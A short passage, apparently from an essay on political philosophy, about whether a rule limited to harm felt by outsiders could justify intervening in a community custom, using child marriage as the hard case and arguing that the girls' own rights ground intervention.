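The filter becomes much harder to apply if the custom is marrying off 12-year-old girls. Outsiders' disgust still doesn't count, but the girls' injuries do, and these occur whether or not anyone disapproves. As with the AI tutors, the harm falls inside the community, so a rule based only on effects on outsiders would protect the custom. A centre that intervened for the girls would need to justify this by their rights and could ignore the size of the spillover.
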